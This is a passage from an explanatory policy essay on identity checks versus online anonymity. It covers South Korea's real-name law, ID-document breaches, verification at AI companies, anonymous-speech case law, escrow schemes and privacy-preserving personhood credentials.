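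The dots also show how such a mark weakens once people understand it. In 2018 Richter, Escher and colleagues at the Technical University of Dresden published *Forensic Analysis and Anonymisation of Printed Documents*, along with free software that prints extra dots to make the code unreadable. A careful counterfeiter can use this software, but someone printing a leaflet at home has probably never heard of it.

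### South Korea's real-name law

South Korea went much further in 2007 by requiring large websites to identify everyone who posted. Both main parties supported the law after several celebrity suicides that people blamed on malicious comments, according to *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online* (Lee, 2012).

The Constitutional Court of Korea's *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1, Sub-paragraph 2* (2023), an English translation of its 2012 judgment, explains that the law let users post under a nickname only after the site had verified who they were. The site usually paid a credit-rating agency to check the user's name against their resident registration number, which every Korean citizen has. It kept the verification data until six months after the post came down, or indefinitely if nobody deleted the post. The law covered 35 sites in 2007 and 153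 after the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 daily users in 2009.

The law may have reduced abuse a little. Cho and Kim, in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, compared two political forums for 60 days before and after the law. On the forum that used nicknames, the share of posts containing swear words fell from 5.16% to 3.71%, whereas in the same weeks of 2006 it had risen from 5.95% to 6.68%. On a newspaper's forum that already displayed real names, the share hardly changed.

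Two details make this result hard to interpret. Most large sites had already collected registration numbers when people signed up, so for many users the law changed only their beliefs about what information the site held. Cho and Kim also followed individuals who had used swear words before the law took effect. Those who posted once a month became less likely to swear again, but the heaviest posters became more likely to. Some of the overall improvement may therefore have come from a change in who was posting.

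Other evidence is less favourable. According to Global Voices' *South Korea* (2012), the regulator found that malicious comments fell by only 0.9 percentage points between 2007 and 2008, from 13.9% of the total. MIT Media Lab's *The Real Name Fallacy* argues that thirty years of experiments do not show that real names make people behave better, and that requiring them could worsen harassment. All of this evidence concerns insults, which people often write on impulse, so it's a poor guide to whether identity checks deter fraudsters, who plan ahead.

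In July 2011 hackers stole the records of 35 million users from SK Communications, which ran the web portal Nate and the social network Cyworld. That was equivalent to about 70% of South Korea's population. The records included names, telephone numbers and encrypted registration numbers, which Koreans could almost never change at the time. The law required sites to keep verification data, though it had not created this database.

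The court unanimously struck down the law on 23 August 2012. It accepted that preventing abuse was a legitimate aim and rejected the claim that the law was censorship, since nobody vetted what people wrote. But it found that the government could achieve the same aim with less harm. Police could often trace an offender through an internet address, websites could take posts down, and victims could sue. An offender who used someone else's name and number would also get past the identity check.

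The judges also doubted that the law worked. The regulator's own research showed no significant fall in defamatory posts, and users were moving to foreign sites and to social networks that the law didn't cover. YouTube had switched off uploads and comments on its Korean version, but Koreans could get around this by choosing another country in their settings. Foreigners and Koreans abroad without a registration number could not post. The court said the law treated citizens "as if they are all potential wrongdoers" and made leaks and misuse of their data more likely.

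Some identification requirements remained afterwards. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2013* (2013) notes that mobile phone companies still required ID numbers, so police could often trace a phone number to a name. In 2022 the same court upheld a real-name rule for public institutions' message boards by five votes to four, as Choi reported in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*.

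### When the documents leak

In October 2025 the chat service Discord announced that someone had broken into the systems of 5CA, a company that handled some of Discord's customer support. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) estimates that the intruder may have seen photographs of identity documents that about 70,000 users had sent in to appeal decisions about their age. The attackers gave other numbers, which Discord told The Record were incorrect and part of an extortion attempt.

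Three months earlier, Tea, an app on which women warn each other about men they have dated, had leaked about 13,000 selfies and identity photographs that women had submitted to verify their identity. Tea said it had kept the images to comply with law enforcement requirements on cyberbullying, which means it kept them so that the authorities could trace its users.

Both incidents were far smaller than the one at IDScan.net, a New Orleans company whose equipment scans driving licences, mostly at shop counters and check-in desks. In *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms*, Krebs (2026) reports that the breach exposed scans of more than 153 million American and Canadian licences, including the US defence secretary's. The company says the intruder had access from 4 April to 2 September 2026. In *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans*, Smalley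 (2026) adds that the company's notice about the breach contained an instruction to search engines not to list it.

IDScan's default setting kept every scan, and businesses on its cheapest plan could not change that. The businesses only needed to know whether a licence was genuine and the customer old enough, so the image could have been deleted a second later. The law often doesn't require deletion. For example, Illinois makes cannabis shops scan every customer's ID but sets no time limit for keeping the image. Craig Keefner, an industry analyst, told Krebs that legislators had worked on requiring checks and neglected the data those checks leave behind. His group looked at 26 companies that sell ID-scanning equipment and found that ten published nothing about how long they keep ID images.

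A breach at one company also weakens the checks at others. The stolen files included infrared and ultraviolet images of at least some licences, which show security features that scanners check. Experts warned Krebs that forgers could use these images as templates for fake licences that pass automated checks. A fraudster could then open an account in the name of someone who had bought cannabis in Illinois.

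A provider that loses a watermark key can switch to a new one for future content. A customer can replace a licence with some trouble, but not a face or a date of birth.

### Identity checks at AI companies

AI providers have started to ask for identity documents too. Anthropic began asking some Claude users in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a user may see the request when trying to use certain capabilities, or as part of routine integrity checks and other safety and compliance measures. The user shows a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie. Persona, an outside firm, collects and holds the images. Anthropic doesn't copy them but can view them through Persona's system, such as when reviewing an appeal. It promises not to train models on the data or share it with others, except in response to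 valid legal process.

Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* dates the matching policy change to 8 July 2026 and limits it to consumer accounts. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), a spokesperson described the checks more narrowly than the help page does, as a way for a small group of users with flagged accounts to appeal. The data can include a template of the user's facial geometry. Anthropic limits how long Persona may keep the data, but CyberInsider found that the policy gives no specific period.

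OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* says that customers may have to verify a business, a person or both before they can use certain models or features, and that one person can verify only one account or organisation. Advertisers need only the business check, so a fraudster with a shell company might be able to advertise with OpenAI without showing a passport.

OpenAI keeps less data from age checks. Its *Age prediction in ChatGPT* states that Persona deletes the ID or selfie within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an estimated age. A seven-day limit stops old documents from piling up, but it gives less protection against an intruder who stays for months. Krebs found that the thieves at IDScan had been copying scans as they came in. OpenAI can also estimate a user's age without a document, from signals such as the topics they discuss and the times of day they use the service.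 Users who don't want this can show Persona an ID where that option is available, so they have to choose which kind of privacy to give up.

An identity check at a chatbot company is more intrusive in one way than a check at a video site, because people tell chatbots things they never intend to publish. The engineer might ask a chatbot whether the law protects whistleblowers, months before she decides to record anything. If the provider has both her passport and her chats, it has a record of what she was thinking about, linked to her name. Members of the US Congress questioned Persona and four other companies about data security in November, after the IDScan breach. Persona was not involved in that breach, but it now holds documents for both of the largest independent AI companies.

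### Anonymous speech and paid distribution

In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a proposed school tax in Westerville, Ohio. Some were signed only "Concerned parents and tax payers", and the state fined her $100 because its law required campaign leaflets to carry the author's name. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court ruled for her by seven votes to two, calling anonymity "a shield from the tyranny of the majority". The court reasoned that readers learn little about whether a leaflet is right from the name of an author they don't know, and that Ohio could punish fraud and libel directly.

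People who criticise a government or an employer need this protection most. The Korean judges likewise argued that anonymity lets people without power criticise the majority and the state. A name can be dangerous even if it is only kept on file. In 1958 the Supreme Court refused to let Alabama see the membership list of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, because people known to be members had lost their jobs and faced violence. A dissident abroad faces an added risk, because the secret police where they live may be able to read a file that a democratic court would open only for good reason.

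The law protects anonymity somewhat less when people pay to reach an audience. In *McIntyre*, the Supreme Court distinguished requiring a name on her leaflets from requiring campaigns to report their spending. In *Citizens United* (2010), eight of the nine justices upheld rules requiring the sponsors of election broadcasts to identify themselves. The EU has required political advertisements to name their sponsor since October 2025.

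There are decent reasons for treating the two differently. Advertisers and robocallers choose to interrupt thousands of people who didn't ask to hear from them. They are also already paying customers of a business, so an identity check adds less to what others know about them. And they can still speak anonymously when they aren't advertising. These reasons apply to the fraudster, who bought an advertisement and thousands of calls, but not to the engineer, who only posted a recording.

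The distinction also has drawbacks. A small human rights group may need advertisements to be heard at all. Google and Meta responded to the EU's political advertising rules by refusing political advertisements there, which shut out honest sponsors along with secretive ones. The argument is also much stronger for payment than for audience size. If a law required a name from anyone whose video passed a million views, the engineer would lose her anonymity because people found her warning important.

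Identifying someone to an official is also different from displaying their name publicly. Colorado used to require people collecting signatures for ballot measures to wear name badges. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Buckley v. American Constitutional Law Foundation* (1999). It preferred another Colorado requirement, a signed statement that collectors filed later, because nobody could use that to harass them while they were talking to voters. Domain registrars similarly removed personal names from the public WHOIS directory but kept them on file.

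### Checking fewer people

The simplest way to protect privacy is not to collect identity documents. A law can exempt small sellers, as the American marketplace law does, or a business can ask for identification only after a credible complaint, as the Dutch domain registry does.

If the video site checks only uploaders who earn money or buy promotion, and these are 2% of its ten million uploaders, it holds identity documents for 200,000 people. If three-quarters of the 2,000 fraudsters are in that group, the site holds about 130 honest people's documents for each fraudster's, compared with 5,000 if it checked everyone. The other 500 fraudsters avoid the check, but they earn nothing through the site.

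Thresholds give people a reason to split their sales across accounts. A fraudster who has to show a passport after $5,000 in sales can open ten accounts and stop each one at $4,900. It is hard for the site to recognise that the ten accounts belong to one person if it hasn't identified the holder of any of them. A shared bank account may show the connection, and so might the kind of credential described below.

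### Holding the name in escrow

A second protection is to keep the name separate from the content. Under an escrow arrangement, an independent body checks the engineer's passport and gives the video site only a number. The site records her posts under that number without learning who she is, and the escrow body doesn't see what she has posted. A court can order the two to link their records.

The escrow body can also split the key to its files so that no single official can open them. In a simple version, the key is the number 7, and the body hides it in the line y = 7 + 3x. It gives a judge the point at x = 1, which is 10, an ombudsman the point at x = 2, which is 13, and itself the point at x = 3, which is 16. Any two of them can combine their points to draw the line and see that it crosses the y-axis at 7. One point alone reveals nothing about the key, because a line through it can cross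 the y-axis at any number. Real systems apply the same principle with enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock.

The protection also depends on what the court requires. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court set conditions for unmasking anonymous posters, and many other American courts have followed or adapted them. The person suing must try to notify the poster, identify the exact statements at issue, and produce enough evidence to support each part of the claim. The judge then weighs the strength of the case against the poster's right to anonymity. The shareholders could probably meet this test easily, but the engineer's managers would have trouble if her recording was true.

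However, escrow keeps just as many documents and puts them in one place, which makes them a target for thieves. A later government can change the conditions for opening the files. Escrow is also too slow to stop a fraud that lasts only a few days.

### Proving a fact without giving a name

Often a site needs to know only one fact about a customer, for example that they are an adult or that they don't already have an account. *Personhood Credentials* (2024), by Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, proposes a way to prove that an account belongs to a real person whom the site hasn't already banned, without revealing which person. It could work like this:

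1. The engineer proves to an issuer, perhaps a government office, that she is a real person who hasn't already received a credential.
2. Her telephone creates a secret number and a matching public one. The issuer adds the public number to its list of valid credentials and never sees the secret.
3. When she joins the video site, her telephone produces a zero-knowledge proof, which is a calculation showing that she holds the secret for some number on the list without showing which.
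4. The telephone also combines the secret with the site's name to produce a pseudonym. It is always the same on that site and different everywhere else.

If she tries to open a second account, even with a new email address after a ban, the site sees the same pseudonym and can refuse. But the site and the issuer can't work out who she is by comparing their records, and two sites can't tell that they share a customer. Fraudsters could no longer buy accounts for ten cents each, because every new one would need another person's credential.

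The credential is designed so that nobody can trace content to a named person. The video site could ban the fraudster for good, but nobody could tell the shareholders the fraudster's name. The credential also doesn't show that a person wrote the content, since its holder can hand the account to an AI system. People can sell or lend credentials, and someone could collect several from issuers that don't compare their lists. Using a single issuer would prevent people from collecting several, but it would give that issuer great power over who can take part online.

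Some information still leaks. The issuer knows who has a credential, and the site learns which issuer vouched for the engineer, which may reveal her country. The fixed pseudonym links everything she does on one site, so a single careless post can connect all of it to her. The site can also see her internet address unless she hides it.

The EU is building a more conventional system, a free phone app called the Digital Identity Wallet that holds official documents and can show single facts from them. A 2024 regulation requires every member state to offer the wallet to its residents by late December 2026. Using it is voluntary, but the largest platforms will have to accept it from users who want to log in with it. Businesses must register in advance what data they intend to ask for. In July 2025 the European Commission also released a design for a separate app that proves only that its user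 is over 18. Five countries agreed to test it first.

The wallet's standard formats let the issuer sign a scrambled version of each fact, such as name, address and date of birth. The user then reveals only the fact that the site needs. But the signature is the same each time, so two sites can compare signatures and tell that they have the same visitor. Issuing a batch of single-use copies solves that problem, but a site and the issuer can still work together to match a copy to a person. In 2024 a group of well-known cryptographers urged the EU to adopt zero-knowledge methods for this reason.

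The wallet can also share a user's full name with a site that is entitled to it, and the user only has to tap a button instead of photographing a passport. This is more secure because the site never receives an image that thieves could reuse. But when asking for a name becomes this easy, more businesses will probably do it. The engineer could then keep her name private only on sites that chose to ask just for her age.
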